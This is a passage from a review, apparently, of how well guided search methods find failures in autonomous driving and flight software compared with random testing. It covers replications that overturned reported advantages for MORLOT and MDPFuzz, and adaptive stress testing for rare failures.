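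The paper's own method is soft actor-critic, a form of reinforcement learning that controls the adversary's steering and acceleration at every moment. The alternative is the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of scenarios, keeps the most dangerous and shifts the sampling distribution towards them. It works within a human-written template for the adversary's behaviour. The table gives averages over four repetitions of 1,000 simulations. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

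| Scenario | Method | Failures per 1,000 simulations | Seconds per simulation | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Single lane | Soft actor-critic | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Multi-lane highway | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Multi-lane highway | Soft actor-critic | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

In the single lane, cross-entropy search found five times as many failures per simulation. Chang and colleagues suggest that the template partly explains this. If a person has already described roughly the right manoeuvre, the search only has to adjust its details.

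On the multi-lane highway, soft actor-critic found 31% more failures per simulation than cross-entropy, and Chang and colleagues call it more sample-efficient. But each of its simulations took more than three times as long, so cross-entropy found 2.5 times as many failures per hour. If soft actor-critic also needed training runs beyond the 1,000 simulations, its time per failure was even higher.

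In the single lane, soft actor-critic found more varied failures. They left smaller gaps (dispersion of 0.903 against 0.954, where lower is better) and were slightly more evenly spread (discrepancy of 0.094 against 0.111). On the highway, soft actor-critic had slightly lower dispersion (0.83 against 0.85), but cross-entropy had lower discrepancy (0.092 against 0.147).

Chang and colleagues also conclude that soft actor-critic finds more realistic failures, because its adversary behaves more like an ordinary driver. The evidence for this is weak. On the highway, the average divergence from ordinary driving was 0.009 for soft actor-critic and 0.087 for cross-entropy, but the standard deviations (0.171 and 0.15) were larger than the difference. Soft actor-critic's highway collisions were more clearly distinguished by their severity, with a risk score of 0.40 against 0.23 for cross-entropy.

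Without a random baseline, we cannot tell how much either method gains from guidance. When more than half of the single-lane simulations end in failure, random draws from the same template might also have found many failures.

### What developers found for their own tools

Most older comparisons come from the people who built the search method. These studies tend to use complete driving systems or industrial components, and their reported effects range from modest to very large.

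*SCENORITA* (Almanee, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested Apollo 6.0 on three maps of places in California. Its evolutionary search places up to 70 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians around the tested car. Five oracles check for collisions, speeding, slow lane changes, fast acceleration and hard braking. Each method ran for 12 hours per map, with five repetitions. Clustering then merged violations with similar locations, speeds and other features.

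The full search found an average of 1,026 unique violations over the three maps, 24% more than the 826 found by random generation. Both took about 63 seconds per test, so almost all of the lead came from finding more unique violations per test. With duplicates included, the lead was only 12% (1,368 against 1,225), because a larger share of random generation's violations were repeats.

Almanee and colleagues also ran a version of their search that swaps whole road users between scenarios without mixing their individual properties. It found 831 unique violations, almost the same number as random generation. In this trial, the search did measurably better than random generation only when it could also mix those properties, for example by combining one vehicle's starting point with another's speed.

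The lead also depended on the type of violation. The full search found 46% more collisions than random generation (386 against 264) but only 8% more unsafe lane changes (291 against 269). Almanee and colleagues attribute this to the fitness functions. The collision function uses the positions of other road users, which the search controls directly, while the other functions mostly describe the tested car.

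In a later evaluation on Apollo 7.0, scenoRITA's developers dropped the random baseline and compared the tool with two other searches. Their collision oracle excluded crashes for which the other road user was wholly responsible. scenoRITA found 62 unique collisions in twenty 12-hour runs, about three per run, compared with about 129 per run in 2021. The Apollo version and the number of road users had also changed, so the oracle may not explain the whole drop. The 46% lead in collisions comes from the 2021 evaluation and may not hold under the later oracle.

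**AV-Fuzzer** tested an older version of Apollo, 3.5, on a freeway and an urban road. Its search evolves the manoeuvres of nearby vehicles, explores more closely around near misses, and restarts from unfamiliar scenarios when it stops improving. Each method ran for 10 hours per road, apparently only once. A simulation took 3.6 minutes on average, so each method could run only about 170 tests per road.

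AV-Fuzzer found 5 safety violations on the freeway and 8 on the urban road. Random generation found none on the freeway and 1 on the urban road, while a reinforcement learning method found 3 and 2. AV-Fuzzer needed nearly three hours on each road to find its first violation, so it spent much of its search time reaching scenarios where failures occur.

The developers then extended the search to 200 hours. AV-Fuzzer reached 59 violations, which the developers sorted into five types by trajectory and likely cause. All five types had appeared among the first 13. In 200 hours, random generation found only one of the types and reinforcement learning found two. This difference in types is a stronger result than the count of violations, because random generation did not catch up even with ten times the search time.

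*Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (Ebadi, Moghadam and colleagues, 2021) describes an entry to the 2021 IEEE Autonomous Driving AI Test Challenge. The entrants ran the trial against random generation themselves, and it was not a ranking by the organisers. In their scenario, a pedestrian crosses in front of a car that Apollo 6.0 is driving, and the search varies the pedestrian's path, the speeds, the colours, the weather and the time of day.

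With 200 simulations of about 10 seconds each, the evolutionary search found twice as many collisions as random generation. That is little more than half an hour in total, so guided search can help even in a short test campaign. The failing tests it found also differed somewhat more from one another, with average distances between their parameters of 4.1 to 4.7, compared with 3.2 to 4.2 for random generation.

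The doubling is less certain than it looks because Ebadi and colleagues report averages without stating the number of runs, and many of the failures did not recur when they repeated the same test. Their fitness function also gives a very large bonus for any collision, so the search favours a scenario as a parent for new ones even if its collision happened by chance.

In *An empirical comparison of combinatorial testing and search-based testing*, Klück, Li and colleagues (2023) tested two industrial prototypes of an automatic emergency brake. They took the scenarios from the test protocols of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars. Each scenario contained up to three other vehicles and two pedestrians, and any crash counted as a failure.

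The genetic algorithm searches for tests that minimise the time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed. Klück and colleagues combined six short searches, each with 40 starting tests and five generations, into one set of roughly 950 tests. They produced ten such sets for each brake, along with ten random sets of 978 tests. The averages below are calculated from their results for individual sets.

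| Brake | Method | Failing tests per set | Range over ten sets | Share of tests that fail | Crash types found per set (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Genetic algorithm | 198 | 104 to 267 | 19.9% | 3.3 |
| First | Random generation | 39 | 29 to 52 | 4.0% | 2.8 |
| Second | Genetic algorithm | 397 | 109 to 661 | 42.1% | 3.4 |
| Second | Random generation | 34 | 18 to 49 | 3.5% | 3.1 |

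The genetic algorithm found about 5 times as many failing tests as random generation on the first brake and 12 times as many on the second. Its worst set beat the best random set on both brakes, so its lead is secure. The size of that lead on the second brake is uncertain, because five of the algorithm's sets had between 588 and 661 failures and the other five had between 109 and 244. The searches probably either reached a large failing region early or missed it, and combining six of them did not even out the difference.

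The search has only a small lead over random generation in the last column, which counts the types of crash found. Klück and colleagues distinguish five types: hitting the vehicle in front, and hitting either of two pedestrians with the front or the side of the car. On average, the search found about half a type more per set than random generation on the first brake and a third of a type more on the second. On the first brake, front collisions with the second pedestrian appeared in five random sets but only three search sets. Klück and colleagues explain that crashes with the first pedestrian are easier to find, so the search concentrates on them.

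The trial included a third approach, combinatorial testing, which chooses tests so that every valid combination of values for any two parameters appears at least once. Its 978 tests found 36 failures on the first brake, slightly fewer than the random average, and 77 on the second, about twice the random average. But they covered four crash types on the first brake and all five on the second, more than the average set from either of the other methods. When Klück and colleagues covered every valid combination of values for any three parameters, they found all five types on both brakes, but this took 21,418 tests, more than all ten random sets together.

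Results for the second brake raise doubts about the random baseline. Of the 21,418 combinatorial tests on that brake, 286 (1.3%) ended in a front collision with the second pedestrian. At that rate, the 9,780 random tests should have produced about 130 such crashes, but they produced none, so the random sets must have contained a very different mix of scenarios. Klück and colleagues drew parameter values at random and then deleted invalid combinations, which can make some kinds of scenario much rarer than others. Another way of drawing random tests might have found more or fewer crash types.

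### Trials that compare one kind of guidance with another

Other developers have run trials to find out which guidance works best. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) introduced FITEST to find conflicts between driving functions. For example, an emergency brake and a cruise control may each work well alone but fail when software has to decide which of them controls the car. FITEST counts a failure only if the complete system breaks a safety requirement that the responsible function satisfies when it runs alone.

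Abdessalem and colleagues ran the same evolutionary algorithm with three fitness functions on two versions of an industrial system. The first rewards tests that exercise new branches of the decision software. The second also rewards tests that come close to breaking a requirement, and the third adds a measure of how close the software came to unsafely overriding a driving function. Each fitness function had 12 hours and 20 runs per version.

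| Fitness function | Failures found, first system | Failures found, second system |
|---|---|---|
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Branches and requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches, requirements and unsafe overriding | 5.9 | 7.2 |

Every run, including those that found hardly any failures, exercised all branches of the decision software, so branch coverage was a poor indicator of how many failures a run would find. With the same algorithm and budget, searches using the best fitness function found more than two and a half times as many failures as those using the next best. This difference is larger than the one between scenoRITA and random generation.

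The best of the three versions pulled clearly ahead only from the third hour. All three performed equally well after one hour and hardly differed after two, so a two-hour trial would have found no reliable difference. They levelled off after about ten hours. Abdessalem and colleagues showed four of the failures to engineers at the company that built the systems, who confirmed that they were real and previously unknown.

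A fitness function can also reward variety directly. *A search based framework for automatic generation of testing environments* describes AmbieGen, a tool that its developers ran as a random search, as a genetic search for failures alone, and as a search for both failures and diversity. In preliminary results, the last found the largest number of unique failing scenarios in the same time. To reduce simulation, AmbieGen uses a simplified model of the system under test to estimate how promising a scenario is.

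### What separates large effects from small ones

In the trials with a random baseline, guided search found from 0.5 to 13 times as many failures as random generation. The next table shows the effect of five successful searches and, for each, the share of random tests that revealed a failure the researchers counted. The shares for scenoRITA and AV-Fuzzer are estimates based on the time per test.

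| Search | System under test | Yield of random generation | Failures from search ÷ failures from random generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| scenoRITA | Apollo 6.0 | 40% | 1.2 |
| MDPFuzz | Roach | 6.6% | 1.9 |
| Genetic algorithm | First emergency brake | 4.0% | 5.1 |
| Genetic algorithm | Second emergency brake | 3.5% | 11.6 |
| AV-Fuzzer | Apollo 3.5 | 0.3% | 13 |

The advantage of search over random generation grows as random failures become rarer, as the limit of 1/p predicts. If p, the share of random tests that reveal something new, is 40%, even a perfect search could gain only a factor of 2.5. A developer can therefore learn a good deal about the likely benefit of a search by running a few hundred random tests first.

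The rarity of failures explains only part of the variation in results. The two brakes had almost the same failure rate under random generation, but the effect on one was more than twice that on the other. On Roach, where all methods faced the same failure rate, the five fuzzers' totals ranged from 0.5 to 1.9 times the total for random generation. The results for FITEST and for scenoRITA's separate oracles suggest that much of this spread comes from the quality of the guidance.

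The results also depend on how failures are counted. Klück and colleagues counted every failing test, which favours a search that stays near a failure it has found. If they had counted types of crash in the braking tests instead, they would have reported effects of about 1.2 and 1.1 rather than 5.1 and 11.6. Almanee and colleagues merged similar violations before counting.

Results may also depend on who runs the trial. scenoRITA, AV-Fuzzer and the challenge entry all beat random generation in their developers' own trials, while two of the five fuzzers that Kang and colleagues tested independently did not. Developers know how to adjust their own tool to the system they test, and they have little reason to publish a comparison in which it does worse. But the trials also used different systems and oracles, so they cannot show how much of the difference in results is due to who ran them.

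The largest ratio, 13 for AV-Fuzzer, is also based on the least data. Random generation found only one failure in 20 hours in that comparison, and a second would have cut the ratio to 6.5.

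## Why did some reported advantages over random disappear when the studies were repeated?

Two research groups have repeated published trials of guided search on driving systems, and each time a main finding failed to hold. One trial had compared the adversary MORLOT with random generation, and the other had compared the fuzzer MDPFuzz with a simpler version of itself. We cannot estimate from these two cases how many other results would fail. They are also not a random sample, because one group chose MDPFuzz partly because it had found serious bugs in the code. But both groups looked for the causes in the original programs, so we can see in some detail what went wrong.

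### What the MORLOT trial reported

Ul Haq and colleagues gave MORLOT, random generation, FITEST and MOSA four hours each on a straight road, a left turn and a right turn in CARLA, with ten runs per route. Random generation made the same kinds of small changes as MORLOT but picked them without regard to the situation. MOSA is the evolutionary search that FITEST extends. A method's score was the share of the six requirements that it made Transfuser violate at least once.

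MORLOT scored higher than random generation on every route. If we pick one run of each method at random, the probability that the MORLOT run scores higher is 0.91 on the straight road, 0.99 on the left turn and 0.94 on the right turn, counting a tie as half. Neither FITEST nor MOSA did better than random generation on any route.

The gap was widest for collisions with the car in front. MORLOT caused at least one such collision in 22 of its 30 runs, while the other three methods caused none in a combined 90 runs. MORLOT also made Transfuser run a red light in 8 of 30 runs, which the other methods never did. Ul Haq and colleagues concluded that only MORLOT could control the car in front well enough to cause these violations.

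### A setting that hid collisions

*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison between MORLOT and random generation. It kept the same driving system (Transfuser), routes, requirements and four-hour budget, but doubled the number of runs to 20 per route. It also checked that Transfuser completed all three routes without a violation when nothing interfered with it.

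The published code has a setting called "RL" that controls how the program detects violations. The original instructions did not mention it. When the setting is on, after every time step the program reads the violations recorded by the simulator's sensors and then deletes the record. This suits MORLOT, which needs a reward at every step. The code for random generation reads the record only at the end of a run, after the earlier violations have been deleted, so it has to rely on a second check based on the distances between objects.

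The second check misses most collisions because it measures the distance between the centres of the two objects and reports a collision only if that distance falls to zero. Two cars touching bumper to bumper still have their centres about a car's length apart. The sensors report a collision as soon as the boxes around the two objects overlap. MORLOT was unaffected because the program treats the distance as zero whenever a sensor detects a collision.

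The setting was on by default, so anyone who ran random generation without changing it would have undercounted the failures found. Giamattei and colleagues tested with the setting on and off. The table shows the average number of violations per four-hour run.

| Route | Violations counted | MORLOT | Random generation, with sensors | Random generation, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | All requirements | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
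| Straight | Collisions with car in front | 1.40 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Left turn | All requirements | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Left turn | Collisions with car in front | 9.60 | 9.20 | 0 |
| Right turn | All requirements | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |
| Right turn | Collisions with car in front | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0 |

When both methods use the sensors, their totals differ by less than 7% on every route, and random generation is slightly ahead on the straight road. Giamattei and colleagues found no significant difference in how many requirements were violated or how quickly the methods produced the violations. The choice of oracle mattered far more than the choice of method, as random generation recorded 2.8 to 4.8 times as many violations with sensors as without.

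When only distances were counted, the results for random generation matched those in the original study, including the lack of any collisions with the car in front. Ul Haq and colleagues therefore probably ran their random baseline with the setting on. Their explanation for the missing collisions can't be right for the left turn, where random generation caused more than nine collisions per run once the sensors were counted.

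FITEST and MOSA may have had the same problem, since they also recorded no collisions with the car in front. The replication did not include them, so we don't know whether MORLOT's lead over them is real.

The original results gave reason for doubt. MORLOT starts each campaign by choosing its actions at random, and on two of the three routes it caused a collision with the car in front in all ten runs. It would be odd if four hours of random actions never caused such a collision. A tester can guard against this kind of error by saving a full log of every run and using one separate program to decide which runs failed, for all methods.

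### Why MORLOT learned so little

With the oracle corrected, a method that learns from four hours of simulation did no better than one that does not learn. Giamattei and colleagues identify two causes.

The first reason is the table in which MORLOT stores its estimates. An estimate for a state is only useful if the same state comes up again. MORLOT describes each state with 19 numbers, which, according to the original paper, it simplifies by dividing the road into a grid and rounding speeds to one decimal place. Giamattei and colleagues found that the code instead joins the continuous values into one long string, so a tiny difference in position produces a new state. The table grew almost in proportion to the number of time steps, which means that nearly every state was new.

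Rounding might not have solved this. Even if each of the 19 numbers could take only ten values, there would be 10^19 possible states. A four-hour campaign visits at most about 120,000 of them, because each simulation takes five minutes and has no more than 2,500 steps.

The second cause is that MORLOT always targets the unviolated requirement with the highest current reward. It usually violated the easy requirements early, such as not hitting the car in front or the pedestrian on the straight road. The highest remaining reward was then often for hitting a fixed object such as a traffic sign. The average reward for being near such objects was 6.8, compared with 1.7 for leaving the lane and 0.8 for failing to reach the destination. But no method made Transfuser hit a fixed object in the original trial or the replication, so MORLOT spent the rest of its budget on a requirement it had almost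 no chance of violating.

Ul Haq and colleagues had designed MORLOT to avoid this kind of waste. They argued that if a tester gives each requirement its own share of the time, the share for a requirement that the system never violates is wasted. MORLOT can move its effort between requirements, but it does so based on how close the car is to violating each one, which is weak evidence of whether a violation is possible.

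Two of the other rewards also gave poor guidance. The reward for running a red light is zero until the car runs one. The reward for failing to reach the destination falls as the car progresses along the route, almost regardless of what MORLOT does, so it hardly helps MORLOT identify the actions that delay the car.

### A better learner, with mixed results

Giamattei and colleagues then tested whether reinforcement learning could work on the same task without these obstacles. They gave the learner a single aim, to make Transfuser hit the car in front, and replaced the table with a deep Q-network. This neural network takes the state as input and estimates the value of each action. Because it gives similar estimates for similar states, it can apply what it has learned to states it has never visited.

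They also gave the old table-based learner the same single requirement. It still caused no more collisions than random generation on any route, and it chose all 17 of its actions about equally often. Because there was only one requirement, the choice of requirement cannot explain this result, so the table alone was probably enough to stop MORLOT from learning.

On the straight road and the right turn, the deep Q-network caused about twice as many collisions as random generation, and both differences were statistically significant. It did no better than random generation in the first 50 minutes, when it was still trying many random actions, and did better only afterwards, which suggests that the gain came from learning. But random generation averaged only about one collision per four-hour run on the straight road and less than one on the right turn, so doubling the count meant roughly one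 extra collision per run.

On the left turn, the deep Q-network caused significantly fewer collisions than random generation, which averaged 11 per run, because of the road layout and the way the reward works. Most collisions on this route happen when the car in front hits an obstacle at the start of the bend and stops partly in the lane, where Transfuser fails to avoid the stopped car. Only 4 of the 17 actions affect the car in front, each by a small amount, and random choices tend to cancel out. Under random generation, the car in front therefore drives roughly straight and often hits the obstacle, which is straight ahead of the starting point.

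The deep Q-network receives a small reward at every step for reducing the distance between the two cars, and a very large one for a collision. It learned to steer the car in front closer to the tested car. On the left turn, this earned the small reward but kept the car in front away from the obstacle, and collisions became rare. On the right turn, similar steering took the car in front into roadside obstacles with its tail still in the lane, which led to collisions and the large reward. Whether the reward function helped or hurt therefore depended on the road, and the tester could not have known which without a random baseline on each.

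Giamattei and colleagues repeated the comparison for two other requirements, staying in lane and avoiding the pedestrian. The table compares the number of violations found by the deep Q-network with the number found by random generation, over 20 runs of each method per route.

| Requirement | Straight | Left turn | Right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the car in front | More | Fewer | More |
| Stay in lane | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
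| Avoid the pedestrian | Fewer | No significant difference | Fewer |

The deep Q-network was significantly better than random search in two of the nine comparisons and significantly worse in three. In the left-turn trial with the pedestrian, its advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.0505), and Giamattei and colleagues estimate that a reliable answer would take about 140 runs. They say in their abstract that the deep Q-network outperforms random search, but this holds for only one requirement on two routes.

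They also suggest that reinforcement learning is most useful where random generation rarely finds a violation. The results give this some support, since all three losses came where random generation found violations easily, and both wins came where it found about one per run or fewer. But two wins are weak evidence, and the misleading reward could also explain the left-turn result.

Giamattei and colleagues propose several changes that might help the learner further, but they did not test them. They suggest describing the cars by their positions relative to each other, so that the same situation at two points on the road counts as one state. They also suggest larger actions, such as "change lane", and a reward based on the probability of a collision instead of distance alone.

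### MDPFuzz without its novelty model

The main innovation in MDPFuzz was its novelty model, a statistical model that rates how much a new run differs from earlier ones. To test whether it helped, Pang and colleagues ran an ablation, comparing MDPFuzz with a version that had no novelty model and kept scenarios only when the reward fell. They reported that the full version found more failures in 12 hours. They did not include random generation in the comparison.

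In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) checked this result. They first ran the original code, with and without repairs, then rewrote both fuzzers from the published description and compared them with random generation.

The original code included the simpler fuzzer for only one of the four tasks, the walking robot. That version still calculated how new each sequence was, then ignored the result. When Mazouni and colleagues asked about the missing versions, the original authors suggested making them in the same way. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that the published comparison had used such versions. If so, the simpler fuzzer spent all the computing time the novelty model required without using its results. Because the comparison set a limit in hours, this would have put the simpler fuzzer at a serious disadvantage.

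They found another serious bug in a game where several agents must reach landmarks without colliding. The program was meant to store each test's starting position but stored its end position instead. It then altered these end positions to create new tests, many of which finished almost at once. The full version of MDPFuzz beat the simpler fuzzer with the bug in place, as Pang and colleagues had reported, but lost to it once the bug was fixed. The bug was therefore probably present when Pang and colleagues ran their trial.

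After the repairs, the simpler fuzzer found more failures on three of the four tasks. On those three, it ran as many tests as the full version in less than half the time. On CARLA, the only driving task, the full version found more failures in 24 hours, although the simpler one could run the same number of tests in 16 hours.

In the second stage, Mazouni and colleagues used seven tasks, again including CARLA, and gave every method 5,000 tests instead of a fixed time, so the time taken to run the novelty model no longer affected the comparison. Even so, the model did not make the tests more productive. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures as the full version on every task, with 33% more in CARLA and 175% more on the aircraft task.

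The novelty model's settings probably don't explain why its advantage disappeared. Mazouni and colleagues tried 20 combinations of its two main parameters and three values of its threshold, and none gave it a clear advantage.

The evidence is less settled for driving than for the other tasks, because the results for CARLA reversed between the two stages. The change from hours to tests cannot explain the reversal, since it should have helped the full version. One possible reason is that the original code calculates novelty differently from the published description. For example, it updates part of the model with only 10% of the situations in a sequence. The reversal could also be due to chance, because each stage had only three runs per method in CARLA.

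Both fuzzers still beat random generation on six of the seven tasks, including CARLA. The replication therefore supports fuzzing and contradicts only the claim that the novelty model improves it. The one tie was on a task of landing a spacecraft on the Moon, where about 0.5% of random tests fail, or roughly 25 in 5,000. Mazouni and colleagues expected a tie only if the failures were spread evenly, so they ran four million evenly spaced tests to map them. The failures were clustered, and neither fuzzer had exploited this. The task has only two parameters, which may have left little room for a search to improve on random generation.

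Because of the replication, Kang and colleagues used an updated version of MDPFuzz, which came first in their CARLA trial. This version probably lacks the novelty model. In the replication, the model more than doubled the running time on every task except CARLA, but the updated version ran only 19% fewer tests than random generation on the walking robot. The original MDPFuzz is a weaker baseline for new tools than the updated version.

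### What each control can show

Random generation uses the same 17 actions in the same scenarios as MORLOT, so it is in effect MORLOT without the learning. Although a random baseline usually tests a whole method, this one is almost an ablation, a test of a single part. A fair comparison therefore shows directly whether learning helps.

A fuzzer differs from random generation in how it creates, selects and stores scenarios. If Pang and colleagues had compared MDPFuzz only with random generation, they could have reported a real advantage but credited it to the wrong component.

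Removing part of a method (an ablation) can also show where its advantage comes from. Almanee and colleagues found that scenoRITA lost nearly all of its advantage over random generation when it could no longer mix the properties of individual road users.

The control has to remove the component's computing time as well as its influence. Otherwise, a budget in hours will favour the full method. Comparing the methods both per test and per hour, as Mazouni and colleagues did across their two stages, shows whether the component improves the choice of tests and whether the improvement is worth the extra time.

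Kang and colleagues compared only complete methods, so their trial cannot show which part of the updated MDPFuzz produced its lead in CARLA. Two further ablations would help identify that part. In one, the fuzzer would choose among its stored scenarios with equal probability. In the other, it would keep altered scenarios whether or not the reward fell.

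## How much does guided search help when failures are very rare?

In the head-to-head trials, at least a few random tests in every thousand ended in failure. A mature driving system in ordinary traffic may fail in fewer than one test in a million, and random generation then usually finds nothing within a normal test budget. Researchers who study such rare failures report speed-ups ranging from 2 times to more than 100,000 times. By comparison, MDPFuzz, the best fuzzer in the CARLA trial by Kang and colleagues, found 1.9 times as many failures as random generation in 12 hours and 2.3 times as many per test. Part of this gap arises because researchers measure different things, with some looking for any failure, some looking for the most likely failure, and others estimating how often the system fails.

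### Three goals that need different tests

In an invented example, a car approaches pedestrian crossings in ordinary traffic, and its software fails in two kinds of scenario.

| Scenario | Share of ordinary traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian steps out late | 1 in 10,000 | Always fails |
| Low sun hides the pedestrian | 3 in 10,000 | Always fails |
| Everything else | 9,996 in 10,000 | Always passes |

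Suppose the failure rate is 4 in 10,000, and low sun causes three failures for every one caused by a late pedestrian. A tester who wants to find any failure can stop after finding one with a late pedestrian, but a tester who wants the most likely failure has to find one caused by low sun. Estimating the failure rate requires covering both kinds and knowing how common each is. A search that runs a thousand variations of the late pedestrian finds many failures, but it misses the most likely one and can't give the failure rate.

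Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) worked out the ideal tests for two of these goals in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. They assume that chance affects the outcome of a test, so each starting condition x has its own probability of failure, r(x). If a tester knew r(x), the quickest way to find a failure would be to run the most dangerous starting condition repeatedly. The most precise estimate of the failure rate would come from sampling in proportion to f(x) × √r(x), where f(x) is how often x ordinarily occurs. This spreads the tests over all the starting conditions that can lead to failure and favours the common ones.

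They also measured the difference on driving agents in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, where tests varied the shape of the track and any collision with a wall counted as a failure. They trained a neural network to predict r(x) from records of the agent's training, because earlier versions of an agent fail more often but in related ways. To search for a failure, the program drew many random tracks and ran only the one with the highest predicted risk.

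In the median case over five agents, this search needed 198 times fewer tests than random generation to find a failure (about 5 compared with 1,000). The same kind of prediction helped much less with measuring how often failures happen. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, took 750 tests instead of 11,000, or about 14 times fewer.

The gain was also smaller when measured in time. Random generation took 2.7 hours on average to find a failure, and the guided search took 1.1 minutes. Including the 5 minutes needed to train the network, the guided search was 27 times faster. An outside tester without the agent's training records would first have to produce similar data.

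### How adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing is designed for the second goal. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2020) defines the target as the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. A simulator normally draws disturbances, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or a sensor error, from a probability distribution. In adaptive stress testing, an adversary trained by reinforcement learning controls them instead.

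At each time step t, the adversary picks a disturbance xₜ. The simulator moves the road users, produces the sensor readings and lets the driving software respond. The adversary then receives the reward log f(xₜ | sₜ), where f is the probability density of that disturbance in the current state sₜ. Unlikely disturbances have low densities, so they earn less. When the run ends, the adversary receives a fixed reward, often zero, if there was a failure. If there was none, it loses an amount d that reflects how far the run was from a failure. The total is

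Σ log f(xₜ | sₜ) + (fixed reward if the run failed, −d if it did not).

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so a higher sum means a more likely sequence. Suppose each disturbance is either mild, with probability 0.9, or strong, with probability 0.1. Over ten steps, a collision that needs two strong disturbances scores −5.4, and one that needs four scores −9.8. The first collision gets the higher score because it is 81 times as likely. The penalty for ending without a failure should be large enough that any collision scores higher than any near miss. This rewards the adversary for causing a collision first and then for finding more likely ones.

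Testers cannot see the internal state of many simulators. For these simulators, Lee and colleagues let the adversary choose the seeds of the random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same disturbances, so the tester can replay any failure without access to the state.

The method returns individual failures with a probability density for each, but not a failure rate, which depends on all the ways the system can fail. "Most likely" means most likely under the tester's model of the disturbances, and that model may be crude.

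### The crosswalk experiment

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The car followed a simple driving model that ignores pedestrians until they are on the road. The adversary controlled each pedestrian's acceleration in two directions and the errors in the car's measurements of that pedestrian's position and speed.

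The experiment compared two ways of training the adversary. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible disturbance sequences and extends the branches that have earned high rewards or that it has seldom tried. Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network that chooses disturbances based on where the pedestrians are relative to the car and how fast they are moving.

Koren and colleagues compared the two methods by simulator steps, because the programs were too different to compare running times fairly. For tree search, they averaged the number of steps to a collision over 100 runs, then multiplied by 100 to represent the steps needed for confidence in the result. They don't describe doing this for deep reinforcement learning, so the table also shows the average for a single run. Distances are from the centre of the lane, and a reward closer to zero means a more likely collision.

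| Scenario | Tree search, steps as reported | Tree search, steps per run | Deep learning, steps | Tree search, reward | Deep learning, reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m away | 491 million | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 16.1 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

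Koren and colleagues conclude that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did, but their figures support this for only two of the three scenarios. In the third, with one pedestrian 4 m away, it needed 43% of the reported tree search steps. The reported tree search counts include a multiplication by 100. Without it, deep reinforcement learning needed 43 times as many steps as tree search in the third scenario, and 16% and 6% as many in the other two. The tree search count also stops at a collision, while the deep reinforcement learning count continues until the solution settles.

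The evidence on likelihood is better. Deep reinforcement learning found a more likely collision than tree search in all three scenarios, although the pedestrian was to blame in two of them. Part of its lead came from sensor errors, which tree search could not reduce to zero. When Koren and colleagues removed these errors from the calculation, tree search's rewards improved to −71, −15 and −104, but deep reinforcement learning's were still higher.

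The experiment compared the two adversaries with each other but not with random generation, usually called Monte Carlo in this field, so it cannot show that either one beats random generation. Koren and colleagues say that random generation is inefficient because failures are rare, but they did not measure how inefficient it was here. A pedestrian who starts 4 m away and keeps walking should be hit, so random generation might have found that collision within a few tests.

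### Evidence from aviation

A trial in aviation does include a random baseline. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (Moss, Lee and colleagues, 2020) tested software that turns a flight plan into a detailed path for the autopilot. Each test was a flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles with randomly placed waypoints and winds. The software failed if the stated length of a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by its angle and radius.

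Each method ran 5,000 tests. One alternative, the cross-entropy method, gradually shifted its sampling towards dangerous tests. Another drew routes from a database of real flight procedures, as the developers did in their own testing.

| Method | Failures | Share of tests that failed | First failure (test number) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes from the database | 0 | 0% | None |
| Direct Monte Carlo | 5 | 0.1% | 128 |
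| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 0.5% | 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | 88% | 61 |

Adaptive stress testing found 879 times as many failures as direct Monte Carlo, close to the limit of 1,000 times (1/p) when the failure rate p is 1 in 1,000. For roughly the first 500 tests, it behaved much like random generation. Almost all of the gain came later, from repeating failures it had already found. Moss and colleagues note that some of the failures may differ only slightly and that many came from two identical waypoints in a row.

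The results for the first failure are weak evidence, since they appear to come from one run of each method. Direct Monte Carlo also found a failure early by luck, after 128 tests, when the average at this failure rate is 1,000 tests.

A search method can find more failures but less likely ones, as the cross-entropy method did. It found nearly five times as many failures as direct Monte Carlo, but Moss and colleagues calculate that these were less likely in normal operation by a factor of more than 10^160. They calculate that failures from adaptive stress testing were 13 times as likely as those from direct Monte Carlo. Both factors are uncertain because the paper's printed formula divides logarithms, which does not fit how the paper interprets the results.

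Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to compare ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision, with its predecessor, TCAS. They ran two simulators side by side and rewarded the adversary when one system failed and the other did not. Out of 2,700 starting situations, 10 led to a near collision with ACAS X alone. In the reverse search, 22 led to a near collision with TCAS alone. A developer could use the same technique to check whether a new version of driving software fails where the old one did not. The counts suggest which system is safer but do not measure either system's failure rate.

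### Estimating a failure rate from dangerous tests

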